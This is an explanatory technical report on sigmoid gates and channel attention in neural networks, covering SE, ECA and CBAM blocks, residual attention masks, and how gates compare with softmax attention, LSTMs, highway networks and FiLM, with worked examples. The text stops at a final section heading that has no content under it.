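# Attention as a vector of gains between 0 and 1: how gates on feature maps work and what their values mean

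## Feature maps, gains and gates

In machine learning, a gate is a number between 0 and 1 by which a neural network multiplies one of its internal signals. A gate near 1 leaves the signal almost unchanged, and a gate near 0 almost removes it. Many image classification networks compute one gate for each feature they extract from a picture, a technique called channel attention in computer vision. Some current language models apply gates of the same form to the vectors they compute from text. Because the values run from 0 to 1 and the literature calls the technique "attention", people tend to read them as measures of how important each signal is to the model's output. Whether that reading is correct depends on what the gate multiplies and what effect the multiplication has.

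### Layers, filters and feature maps

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to each sum. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, write this step as r⁽ˡ⁾ = f(W⁽ˡ⁾r⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾), where r⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of layer l's outputs (its activations), W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights, b⁽ˡ⁾ holds constants added to the sums, and f is the function. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

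Training sets the network's weights. It starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired answer, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient, which is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, gives that direction. Where the slope is close to zero, training barely changes that weight, which will matter for gates.

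Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, whose weights come in small grids called filters. For example, a filter might have three rows, each (−1, 0, 1). The network lays it over a patch of three by three pixels, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the nine products to get the filter's response. If the patch has uniform brightness, the positive and negative terms cancel and the response is 0. If the patch is dark on the left (pixel value 0) and bright on the right (pixel value 1), the response is 3. So this filter responds to vertical edges. The network slides the same filter across the whole image and records the response at each place. The resulting grid, usually coarser than the original image, is a feature map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly.

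A layer has many filters and therefore many feature maps. Yang and Wang, like most of the literature, also call a feature map a "channel". In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the first layer turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 64 maps of 112 by 112 responses each, and the last layers have 2,048 much smaller maps. Filters after the first layer work on the previous layer's maps instead of on pixels. Each one adds up evidence from all the incoming channels, so it can respond to a combination, such as two edges that meet in a corner. When Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an early deep image network, in 2014, they found that the early layers detected edges and the deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

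A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token position. Every layer updates that vector, as the programming blog Made of Bugs explains. A channel is one component of the vector, such as the 17th number. Its activation is a single value, whereas a channel in an image network has a whole map of values.

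A gate acts on a channel, but that channel may not stand for one recognisable thing. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2021) write in *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* that different channels usually represent different objects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, is more cautious. It separates the places where computation happens from the features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses, and it notes that a single coordinate may take part in several features. This second account seems safer, so this report treats what a channel represents as a separate question from how a gate acts on it.

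### What a gate does to a feature map

The best-known gates on feature maps come from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*. Write u_c for the feature map that filter number c produces, and g_c for that channel's gate. The gated map is

y_c = g_c × u_c.

A layer with C channels has C gates, which form a gate vector g = (g_1, …, g_C) with every entry between 0 and 1. Gating the whole layer is usually written as y = g ⊙ u, where ⊙ (element-wise multiplication) multiplies the matching entries of two lists. For example, (0.9, 0.5) ⊙ (1, 2) = (0.9, 1.0). Each channel is scaled only by its own gate, so this step does not mix channels.

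When a gate multiplies a feature map rather than a single number, it multiplies every position in the map by the same value. Liu and Tung (2026) use this operation in *ConCA*, a recent design for telling apart similar bird species or aircraft models, and describe the gate as broadcast over the spatial dimensions. In the version of ResNet-50 to which Hu and colleagues added gates, the early blocks have 256 maps of 56 by 56 responses, or roughly 800,000 numbers. The gate vector has 256 entries, each of which scales 3,136 responses.

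Suppose one row of a feature map reads (0, 4, 8).

- With a gate of 1 the row stays (0, 4, 8). Liu and Tung rely on this when they add gates to a network that has already learned its features: they start every gate close to 1, so that at first the network behaves as it did before.
- With a gate of 0.5 the row becomes (0, 2, 4). The strongest response is still in the third place and still twice the second. The gate has turned the map down without changing its pattern.
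- With a gate of 0 the row becomes (0, 0, 0), and whatever the filter had detected, anywhere in the image, is gone from this layer's output.

A gate between 0 and 1 can leave a feature unchanged or shrink it towards zero, but it cannot amplify the feature or change its sign. Some of the standard vocabulary obscures this. Hu and colleagues write that their network learns to "selectively emphasise informative features", and *Revisiting the Ordering of Channel and Spatial Attention* (2026) describes the multiplication as a way to "enhance important channels". With gates no larger than 1, emphasis can only be relative. For example, a channel with a gate of 0.9 stands out if its neighbours have gates of 0.3.

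Gain is the more general term for any number that multiplies a feature's activity. A gain of 2 doubles the activity, and a gain of −1 reverses its sign. A gate is a gain that stays between 0 and 1. Engineers sometimes find this range too narrow. *Before Fusion, Ask What to Keep* (2026), which deals with networks that combine several kinds of input, replaces a gate G with 1 + α(2G − 1), where α is a setting between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the result runs from 0 to 2, so it is a gain but no longer a gate. A gate value of 0.5 becomes 1, which leaves the feature unchanged, and anything above 0.5 amplifies it. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) instead defends the restriction. It compares a gate between 0 and 1 to a "smooth volume control" and prefers it to two alternatives: a function that can reverse a signal's sign, and one with no upper limit, whose value can therefore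 no longer be read as "how much?".

### The sigmoid, and soft and hard gates

Networks compute with weighted sums, and a weighted sum can come out as any number at all. To get a gate from it, most designs apply the sigmoid function,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where x is the score and e ≈ 2.718. A score of 0 gives 0.5. A score of 4 gives about 0.98 and a score of −4 about 0.02, and beyond that the curve flattens out towards 1 and 0. Each channel's score goes through the function separately, so raising one gate takes nothing away from the others. All of them can be near 1 together, or all near 0. (Where the scores come from is the matter of the next section.)

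A gate value of 1 leaves a feature unchanged, but a sigmoid maps a score of zero to 0.5. *ExGate* (Son and Mishra, 2018) started all its scores at zero, so its gates halved every activation before any training. A gate of 0.5 in such a network may be the result of learning, or it may just be the initial value.

Apart from rounding in the computer, a sigmoid gate is strictly between 0 and 1 for any finite score. Gates that can take intermediate values are called soft gates, and even a nearly closed one passes on a scaled-down copy of the map. A hard gate is exactly 0 or 1, so the channel is either off or on.

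A sigmoid gate never reaches exactly zero, so even a strongly damped feature still supplies a small gradient for training. Designers disagree about how useful this is. *Modular Deep Learning Mechanisms for Auditable Next-Day Wildfire Spread Prediction* (2026), which uses a sigmoid gate with one value for each location on a map of the terrain, counts it as an advantage. *Shift-and-Balance Attention* (2021) treats the region of the sigmoid near zero as a defect. The slope of the sigmoid is g(1 − g), where g is the gate's value, so the slope is 0.25 at a gate of 0.5 but only about 0.02 at a gate of 0.02. A gate that has drifted close to zero is therefore slow to open again, and in the meantime the network keeps computing a channel it hardly uses.

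A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so a network needs another function to get exact zeros. In *GRAFT*, a model that predicts how long patients survive, Ashhad, Hoehndorf and Henao (2026) clip a learned number η to the range from 0 to 1: g = max(0, min(1, η)). A value of −0.2 becomes 0, 1.3 becomes 1, and 0.4 stays as it is. During training they add random noise to η before clipping and penalise open gates, which pushes the gates of useless measurements to zero. So a clipped gate can end up hard or soft. Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues (2023) clip gates the same way in *ProtoGate*, which also works with biomedical data. They count a feature as selected whenever its gate is above zero, and point out that a gate of 0.1 still means "selected". This rule is reasonable because a gate of 0.1 still passes the whole pattern to later layers at a tenth of its strength, while a gate of 0 passes nothing.

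### Static and input-dependent gates

Gates also differ in whether they change with the input. A static gate has the same value for every input. In Son and Mishra's network, each gate multiplies an activation a by σ(b), where b is a number fixed by training. Son and Mishra trained one set of gates on pictures of vehicles and another on pictures of animals. A label supplied from outside the network determines which set is used, so the gates are the same for every picture within a task. Ashhad and colleagues likewise learn a single gate vector for all patients, which they interpret as the importance of each measurement for the population as a whole.

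A network computes an input-dependent gate afresh from each input. The gates of Hu and colleagues work this way, so two photographs generally produce different gate vectors. Language models can recompute their gates at every token. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on one such model, describes a sigmoid gate for each output channel of the model's attention layers, which the model computes from its current internal state as it processes the text. Some designs combine fixed and input-dependent gates. The first layer of Jiang and colleagues' gating network applies a hard mask that is the same for all patients, and later layers produce a separate gate vector for each patient, which can restore a measurement that the mask dropped.

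A static gate has the same value for every picture, so its value might describe a task or a data set, but it cannot explain why the network gave a particular answer for a particular picture. Only the value of an input-dependent gate could explain that, and the term "channel attention" usually refers to input-dependent gates.

### A network with three channels

The example used from here on is an image network whose last stage has three channels. For one photograph, the network averages each feature map over all its positions. The average for each channel is its pooled activation, and the three are u = (1, 2, 10). The gates for the photograph are g = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), which a sigmoid gives for scores of about 2.2, 0 and −1.4. Applying the gates before or after the averaging gives the same result, because halving every value in a map also halves its average.

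The network ends in a linear readout, which multiplies each gated activation by a fixed weight and adds the results. The weights are w = (0.5, 1, 1), and the sum is the network's score for a class such as "dog".

| Channel | Pooled activation u | Gate g | Gated activation g × u | Readout weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1 |

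The output is 0.5 × 0.9 + 1 × 1.0 + 1 × 2.0 = 3.45.

Can we tell from the gates alone what this network attended to in the photograph? Guo and colleagues describe channel attention as a process that determines "what to pay attention to", and *Moving object detection from multi-depth images with an attention-enhanced CNN* (2025) describes a module of this type as one that learns "the significance of each channel". If we take these descriptions literally, the network attended most to channel 1, whose gate is 0.9, and least to channel 3, whose gate is 0.2.

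## How a network computes its own gates

Input-dependent gates need scores, and in most image networks the scores come from the same feature maps that the gates then multiply. Hu and colleagues introduced the standard method, the squeeze-and-excitation (SE) block, which engineers can insert after almost any convolutional layer. The block reduces each feature map to one number, passes these numbers through a very small neural network, and uses the outputs as gates.

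### The squeeze-and-excitation block

In a layer with C feature maps of H by W responses each, u_c(i, j) is the response of map c in row i and column j. The block works in four steps.

1. It averages each map over all its positions, which Hu and colleagues call the squeeze: z_c = (1 / (H × W)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ u_c(i, j). This leaves a vector z with C entries.
2. It multiplies z by a weight matrix W₁ and applies the ReLU: h = ReLU(W₁z). The vector h has only C/r entries, where r is the reduction ratio, usually 16.
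3. It multiplies h by a second matrix W₂, which gives C scores, and applies the sigmoid to each: g = σ(W₂h).
4. It multiplies each map by its gate: y_c = g_c × u_c.

Steps 2 and 3 are the excitation, g = σ(W₂ ReLU(W₁z)). Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ along with all the network's other weights, using only the error in the network's final answer. Nobody labels the channels as important or unimportant.

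A filter covers only a small patch of its input, so its response at one place cannot depend on what is at the other end of the picture. The averages cover the whole picture, and the gates computed from them apply that information at every position. But averaging discards location. The rows (0, 4, 8) and (4, 4, 4) both average 4, so the block treats them alike when it computes the gates.

The narrow middle layer keeps the number of weights down. The ReLU between the two matrices lets a gate depend on combinations of channels that a single weighted sum could not capture. Hu and colleagues chose the sigmoid so that several channels could have high gates at once. With softmax, which the next section covers, a higher gate for one channel would leave less for the others.

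### Four channels by hand

Suppose a layer has four channels whose averages for some image are z = (2, 0.5, 1, 0). The reduction ratio is 2, so the middle layer has two entries. The rows of W₁ are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1).

The first row gives 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1, and the second gives 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 1. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged and h = (1, 1). The rows of W₂ are (2, 0), (0, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, −2), and multiplying W₂ by h gives the four scores below.

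| Channel | Average z | Score | Gate | Average after gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 | 0 |

Suppose a second image differs only in channel 3, whose average is 3 instead of 1. The first entry of h becomes ReLU(2 − 3) = 0, the scores become (0, −2, −1, −2), and the gates become about (0.50, 0.12, 0.27, 0.12). Channel 1's gate drops from 0.88 to 0.50 although its average is unchanged. The gate for channel 3 nearly halves while its average triples. Each gate in this block is therefore a function of all the channel averages, and it need not rise when its own channel's average does.

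The example has no constants added to the weighted sums. Hu and colleagues also left them out in their ResNet experiments because they found that the block worked better that way. Without these constants, doubling all four averages doubles all four scores, and most of the gates move closer to 0 or 1, giving (0.98, 0.02, 0.50, 0.002). If all the averages are zero, every gate is exactly 0.5.

### Where the block sits and what it costs

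ResNet-50 consists of 16 larger units, each with a few convolutional layers. A unit does not replace its input x by the result of its layers, F(x). It adds the two, so the output is x + F(x), and the path that carries x past the layers is called a skip connection. Hu and colleagues put the gates on the layers' result before the addition:

output = x + g ⊙ F(x).

A gate of 0 therefore removes only what this unit would have added to the channel, and the contributions of earlier units pass through unchanged.

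Each of the two matrices has C²/r weights, so a block has 2C²/r. At r = 16 that is 8,192 weights for 256 channels and 524,288 for 2,048. ResNet-50 has three units with 256 channels, four with 512, six with 1,024 and three with 2,048, so the blocks add about 2.5 million weights to the network's roughly 25 million. Nearly two thirds of the added weights are in the last three units. Hu and colleagues found that removing the blocks from those three units raised top-5 error (the share of images whose true class is not among the network's five best guesses) by less than 0.1 percentage points. They also observed that many of the gates there stay close to 1.

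Computing the gates increases the operations in one pass through the network by only 0.26%, from 3.86 billion to 3.87 billion, because the network applies the two matrices once per image but applies a filter at every position. Training time increases more. In Hu and colleagues' measurements, a training step went from 190 to 209 milliseconds, or 10% longer, which they attribute partly to graphics software that handles such small operations poorly.

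### Why the block helps

The standard test at the time was ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and 50,000 more for validation. In the main comparison, SE blocks lowered the top-1 error of ResNet-50 (the share of images whose best guess is wrong) from 24.80% to 23.29%. They were also the basis of the winning entry in the 2017 ImageNet competition. These error rates are now out of date. The later version of the SE paper already lists 14.6% for a network trained on about a billion additional images. The experiments that tested the block's parts are of more lasting interest. Hu and colleagues trained the networks in those experiments for longer, so the starting error is lower than in the main comparison.

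| ResNet-50 with | Top-1 error (%) |
|---|---|
| no block | 23.30 |
| the standard block | 22.28 |
| maximum instead of average in the squeeze | 22.57 |
| no pooling at all | 22.93 |
| tanh instead of sigmoid | 23.00 |
| ReLU instead of sigmoid | 23.47 |
| reduction ratio 2 | 22.29 |
| reduction ratio 32 | 22.72 |

The extra weights alone do not seem to explain the network's improvement. Lowering the reduction ratio from 16 to 2 grows the network from 28.1 to 45.7 million weights but does not change the error. Hu and colleagues also tried the block on a narrower layer inside each unit, where it needs only about 0.2 million weights, and still reached an error of 22.48%. This kept most of the gain with a twelfth of the extra weights.

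The version without pooling has as many weights as the standard block, but it computes a separate gate at each position from only the responses there. It achieves about a third of the standard block's improvement. Hu and colleagues conclude that information from the whole image is important. This version changes two things, however, because its gates also vary across the map. The version that takes each map's maximum still uses the whole image, and it keeps about 70% of the improvement, which fits their conclusion.

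The choice of sigmoid matters a great deal, because with ReLU the network does worse than with no block. Hu and colleagues say only that the function must be chosen carefully. One plausible reason is that scores tend to be near 0 early in training. A sigmoid turns such scores into gates near 0.5, while tanh and ReLU turn them into gains near 0, so almost nothing from F(x) gets through. Other properties might also matter: tanh can reverse a feature's sign, and ReLU has no upper limit and a slope of zero for negative scores. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

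Adding blocks to only one of three successive stages lowered the error by 0.27, 0.26 and 0.62 points, respectively. These reductions sum to 1.15 points, close to the 1.02-point reduction from adding blocks everywhere, so the benefit seems to accumulate through the network rather than come from one critical layer.

### Do the channels need each other?

Hu and colleagues attribute the block's success to its modeling of dependencies between channels. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) test this explanation in *ECA-Net* by simplifying the middle of the block. All their versions start from the same averages z, and they report accuracy, which is 100% minus the error.

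| Gates in ResNet-50 | Weights per block | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 75.20 |
| σ(z) | 0 | 76.00 |
| σ(w ⊙ z), one weight per channel | C | 77.07 |
| σ(Wz), one full matrix | C² | 77.42 |
| the SE block | 2C²/r | 76.71 |
| σ of a small convolution over z | 3 | 77.43 |

The second row is remarkable. Here the block has nothing to learn, each gate is just the sigmoid of its own map's average, and accuracy still rises by 0.8 points. With one weight per channel the gates still take no account of each other, and the network does at least as well as with the SE block. Interaction between channels adds something, as the step from 77.07 to 77.42 suggests, but it can hardly be the main reason why gating helps. (The figures for no gates and for the SE block match those that Hu and colleagues published from their own training runs, so small gaps between those rows and the others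 may reflect differences in training.)

Wang, Wu and colleagues blame the narrow middle layer. Once the block has squeezed C averages into C/r numbers and expanded them again, the link between a channel and its own gate is indirect. Their replacement, efficient channel attention (ECA), slides one small filter along the vector z, so that each gate depends on the channel's own average and those of its neighbours:

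g_c = σ(w₁z_{c−1} + w₂z_c + w₃z_{c+1}) for a filter of width 3.

All channels share the same weights. The width k is the odd number nearest to (log₂C + 1)/2, where C is the number of channels, so it grows slowly with C and equals 5 for 256 channels. This adds 80 weights to the whole of ResNet-50, compared with 2.5 million for SE blocks. It is odd that the design relies on neighbouring channels, because their order is arbitrary before training, and there is no reason for channel 17 to be more closely related to channel 18 than to channel 200. Presumably the filters adapt to their neighbours during training.

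### Gates over positions

Some tasks need an answer for every pixel. In medical segmentation, for example, the network labels each point of a scan with the organ or tissue it belongs to. A single gate per feature map says nothing about place, so Guha Roy, Navab and Wachinger (2018), in *Concurrent Spatial and Channel 'Squeeze & Excitation' in Fully Convolutional Networks*, turned the block on its side. At each position they take a weighted sum of all the channels' responses and apply the sigmoid, which gives one gate per position:

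g(i, j) = σ(Σ_c w_c × u_c(i, j)).

This gate multiplies every channel at that position and needs only C weights.

Guha Roy and colleagues tested the gates on brain scans with 27 structures to label, using the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard network called U-Net scored 0.763 without gates, 0.825 with channel gates, 0.837 with position gates and 0.843 with both. Channel gates made the results worse for some of the smallest structures, such as the amygdala. Guha Roy and colleagues suspect this is due to the structures' size, which is plausible because a structure that fills only a few pixels barely changes an average over the whole map.

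To use both kinds, they add the two gated versions of the map. This multiplies u_c(i, j) by the sum of the two gates, a gain that can reach 2. A longer follow-up, *Recalibrating Fully Convolutional Networks with Spatial and Channel 'Squeeze & Excitation' Blocks* (Guha Roy, Navab and Wachinger, 2018), compares addition with multiplying the two versions, taking the larger value at each point, and keeping both side by side. The four methods scored between 0.858 and 0.868, a range far smaller than the variation between scans. Enlarging a second network with an extra pair of convolutional blocks raised its score from 0.771 to 0.823, while adding the gates instead raised it to 0.867 with far fewer weights.

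The follow-up also gives a reason not to read position gates as a map of what matters for the answer. In an early layer, the gates were high on the skull, although the skull counts as background in this task. The researchers guess that the network uses the skull as a reference for locating brain tissue.

*CBAM* (Woo, Park and colleagues, 2018) applies the two kinds of gate one after the other. It computes the channel gates from the maximum of each map as well as its average. The vector of maxima and the vector of averages go through the same two matrices, and the block adds the results before the sigmoid. For the position gates, the block takes the average and the maximum over channels at each position, and slides a 7 by 7 filter over the two resulting grids. The block multiplies each response by both gates, so a channel gate of 0.5 and a position gate of 0.5 reduce it to a quarter of its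 value.

Woo and colleagues describe the channel gates as determining "what" to attend to and the position gates as determining "where". In their training runs, the position gates added little. ResNet-50 had a top-1 error of 24.56%, which fell to 23.14% with SE blocks and to 22.80% with channel gates that use both the average and the maximum. Adding position gates lowered it to 22.66%. When they computed the two kinds of gates in parallel, the error was 22.95%, higher than with their channel gates alone.

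### Stacking many gates

In a deep network the shrinking compounds. After twelve gates of 0.5 in a row, 0.02% of a signal is left. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Residual Attention Network for Image Classification*, a few months before the SE block appeared. Their network computes a mask M with a separate value between 0 and 1 for every channel at every position. To produce the mask, a side branch shrinks the feature maps several times, so that each value draws on a large part of the image, and then enlarges them to their original size. Guo and colleagues point out that predicting such a complete mask takes a lot of computation.

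With plain multiplication, M × F, the networks got worse as they got deeper. Wang, Jiang and colleagues then changed the formula to

H = (1 + M) × F,

so that the multiplier lies between 1 and 2. They compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

| Layers in the main branch | Masks | Error with M × F (%) | Error with (1 + M) × F (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 3 | 5.89 | 5.52 |
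| 92 | 6 | 5.35 | 4.99 |
| 128 | 9 | 5.57 | 4.44 |
| 164 | 12 | 7.18 | 4.31 |

They also measured the average size of the responses in the deepest of these networks. This average fell to almost nothing in the second of three stages with plain multiplication, but not with the new formula. A 452-layer version with the new formula reached an error of 3.90%.

The repair changes what a mask value means. A feature passes through unchanged at M = 0 and doubles at M = 1, so no value of M can remove it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues describe their masks as suppressing noise, but the masks can do this only by amplifying other features more. A value of 0.02 in this network multiplies the feature by 1.02, whereas in a plain gate it would nearly remove the feature.

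SE blocks mostly avoid the problem because the skip connection carries x around the gates. Hu and colleagues tested this by moving the block. When they put the gates after the addition, where they multiply both x and F(x), the error rose from 22.28% to 22.78%, which removed about half the benefit. Gating the input before it enters the layers made no real difference (22.23%). Gating only the skip connection didn't either (22.20%). Those gates shrink x repeatedly, but every unit still adds a new F(x) at full strength. The error seems to rise only when there are gates on every path.

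Masks also affect training. Under plain multiplication, the gradient that reaches the weights behind a feature is multiplied by the mask value, so those weights learn slowly from an image where the value is low. Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that this protects the network from mislabelled examples. With 10% of the training labels corrupted, their 92-layer network had an error 0.8 points lower than that of a 164-layer ResNet, and with 70% corrupted the gap was 1.5 points. This is only modest support, because their network was already half a point better on clean labels and the factor 1 + M never shrinks the gradient.

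### Current designs and uses

In *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation*, Roberts, Tummala and colleagues (October 2026) proposed a compromise between one gate per channel and one per position. They divide the image into regions, average each feature map within each region, and run every region's averages through the same small network, so that each channel gets one gate per region. Their four versions differ in how they divide the image. They tested these versions against older designs in a U-Net, and the table gives results for DUTS, a benchmark for separating an object from its background. The overlap score is the mean of three training runs.

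| Gates | Overlap score (%) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 82.06 | 2.10 |
| SE | 82.41 | 2.83 |
| ECA | 84.07 | 2.58 |
| regions from a 2 by 2 grid | 83.26 | 2.87 |
| regions of similar colour | 83.59 | 8.28 |
| regions learned in training | 84.71 | 3.68 |
| regions from a pretrained classifier | 85.45 | 9.72 |
| regions from DINOv3 | 87.15 | 24.13 |

The best result beats the SE block by almost five points. But ECA is the fairer comparison, because all the region-based versions compute their gates with ECA's small convolution, and neither the grid nor the colour regions beat ECA on this benchmark. The large gain comes with regions from DINOv3, a general-purpose image network that had already learned much about objects from other data. Part of the improvement may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from regional gating. Roberts and colleagues conclude that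 the source of the regions matters more than their flexibility.

Most current work uses the older blocks as ready-made parts. *Lightweight Channel Attention for Efficient CNNs* (2026) still uses the SE block with a ratio of 16 and ECA as reference designs. *Data Efficient Complex Feature Fusion Network For Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2026) uses SE gates with a ratio of 8 on images that record many wavelengths of light. *Glass Segmentation with Fusion of Learned and General Visual Features* (2026) joins the feature maps of two networks, one of them general-purpose, and uses an SE block while reducing the large number of channels that results. ECA suits small devices because it needs little computation, and *Redundant feature screening method for human activity recognition* (2025) uses it and includes tests on the kind of embedded hardware found in wearables.

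Some networks have these gates built in. *Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound Images with Conformal Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares SE, CBAM and a version that handles groups of channels separately, all on top of EfficientNet-B5, an image network with SE blocks throughout. Each option therefore adds one more set of gates to the many that the network already has. Anyone who interprets the added gates as the network's attention would have to explain why they exclude the built-in ones.

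Descriptions of SE blocks have also become less accurate. *COTONET* (2026) presents a detector for cotton bolls at different stages of growth, and credits the SE blocks after its convolutional blocks with "helping focus on relevant regions". An SE gate multiplies every position in a channel's map by the same value, so it can favour a channel that responds to cotton, but not one part of the picture over another within that channel.

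## How gating differs from softmax attention

In work on language models, "attention" usually means softmax attention, which is a different operation from the gates described so far. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, which is built around softmax attention, and most current language models are transformers. Softmax attention also produces numbers between 0 and 1, so readers can easily interpret them the same way as gate values.

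### Softmax attention step by step

A transformer layer multiplies the vector at each token position by three learned matrices to get a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. To update one position, the layer compares that position's query with the keys of all positions.

1. It computes a score for each position j: s_j = (q · k_j) / √d. The dot product q · k_j multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products, and d is the number of entries.
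2. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function: α_j = exp(s_j) / Σₘ exp(s_m), where exp(s) means eˢ. The weights are positive and sum to 1.
3. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results: output = Σⱼ α_j v_j.

Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores would leave the softmax with almost no slope to learn from. A model that writes text from left to right must not look ahead, so it sets the scores of later positions to −∞, which makes their weights exactly 0. The original transformer ran eight of these computations, called heads, side by side in each layer. Each head had its own matrices and worked with vectors of 64 entries. (Whether the weights explain a model's output is a question for a later section.)

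### Relative weights and independent gates

| | Softmax attention | Gate vector |
|---|---|---|
| What each number multiplies | the whole value vector at one position | one channel, at every position |
| Do the numbers compete? | yes, they sum to 1 | no, each depends only on its own score |
| Result | an average of vectors from several positions | a copy of the input with each channel rescaled |

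The squeeze-and-excitation example in the previous section produced the scores (2, −2, 0, −3). The table below shows the outputs of both functions for these scores and for the same scores with 2 added to each.

| Score | Softmax weight | Sigmoid gate | Score + 2 | Softmax weight | Sigmoid gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
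| 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| −3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Adding 2 to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by e², and this factor cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so a weight of 0.86 means that a position scored well above the others, not that its score was high. If we subtract 5 from every score instead, the softmax weights are still the same, but the largest gate is 0.05. Unlike softmax weights, a gate vector can therefore represent "nothing here" (all gates near 0) or "everything" (all gates near 1).

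Softmax weights also depend on how many competitors there are. With a fifth position that also scores 2, the first position's weight falls from 0.86 to 0.46, while a sigmoid gate with the same score stays at 0.88. (The scores behind the gates may still depend on all the channels, as in an SE block.)

A softmax weight can fall because there is more competition or because the match is weaker, and you can't tell from the weight alone how much each contributed. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find the document that answers a question among thousands of documents in its input. In the heads that search for it, the right document's share of the attention fell from 0.82 with 500 documents to 0.002 with 10,000. Having twenty times as many documents would alone cut its odds by a factor of about 20. The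 odds actually fell by a factor of about 2,800, because the right document's score also dropped relative to the others.

Because softmax weights must sum to 1, a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tests this on a task where the model has to respond only at a trigger token. At every other position, a softmax model put nearly all its weight on the first token. A token that collects weight this way, regardless of its meaning, is called an attention sink. A model that used ReLU instead of softmax, so that its weights did not have to sum to 1, was about as accurate, and its weights on the first token stayed near zero.

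Softmax attention moves information between positions by averaging their value vectors, whereas a gate scales each number in place. If every position holds the same value vector v, softmax attention returns v whatever the scores are, because averaging identical vectors leaves them unchanged. A gate vector applied to v shrinks its channels by amounts that depend on the scores.

### Gates in other networks

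Gates are older than both the transformer and the SE block. The best-known early example is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997. An LSTM is a recurrent network: it reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory vector c from step to step. In its usual form, the update at step t is

c_t = i_t ⊙ c̃_t + f_t ⊙ c_{t−1},

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t).

The network computes the new content c̃_t from the current input x_t and its previous output h_{t−1}. It computes the gate vectors i, f and o from the same two vectors by taking weighted sums and applying a sigmoid.

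- The input gate i controls how much of the new content enters the memory.
- The forget gate f controls how much of the old memory remains. Despite its name, a value near 1 means that the network keeps the memory.
- The output gate o controls how much of the memory the network passes on at this step.

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, applied the same idea across layers instead of across time. A highway layer with input x computes

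y = T(x) ⊙ H(x) + (1 − T(x)) ⊙ x,

where H is an ordinary layer and T(x) = σ(W_T x + b_T) is its gate vector. At T = 1 a channel takes the new value, and at T = 0 it keeps the old one. A low gate in this design preserves the feature, whereas a low gate in an SE block removes what the block would have added.

Srivastava and colleagues set the constants b_T to negative values before training, so that the layers mostly copied their input at first. They could then train 100-layer networks on handwritten digits, while comparable networks without gates became much harder to train beyond about ten layers. In one trained 50-layer network, the early layers had the most negative constants, which suggests closed gates, yet their gates were the most open on average. The researchers conclude that the constants make the gates more selective instead of shutting them. A gate's learned constants can therefore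 be a poor guide to its values on actual inputs.

A gated linear unit multiplies one weighted sum of the input by a gate that it computes from another:

GLU(x) = (Wx + b) ⊙ σ(Vx + c).

The gate controls how much of each entry of Wx + b reaches the next layer. Transformers often use such units in the part of each layer that works on one position at a time. Many of these units replace the sigmoid with another function, such as Swish, x × σ(x). Swish has no upper limit and can be slightly negative, so a multiplier computed with it is a gain rather than a gate.

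In all these designs, a network computes its gates from the signals it is already processing. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, take the multipliers from a separate source. Their method, feature-wise linear modulation, lets a question in words control how an image network processes a picture. A second network reads the question and produces two numbers for each feature map:

y_c = γ_c × u_c + β_c.

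The gain γ_c scales the map and β_c shifts it. On CLEVR, a benchmark of questions that take several steps of reasoning about an image, this method halved the lowest previous error. *Visual Reasoning with Multi-hop Feature Modulation* (2018), which extends the method, notes that these layers can amplify a feature map, remove it or reverse its sign. A gain of 0 erases the pattern in the map, but the channel can still pass a nonzero constant to the next layer. For example, with γ_c = 0 and β_c = 3, the row (0, 4, 8) becomes (3, 3, 3).

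### Where gating and attention meet

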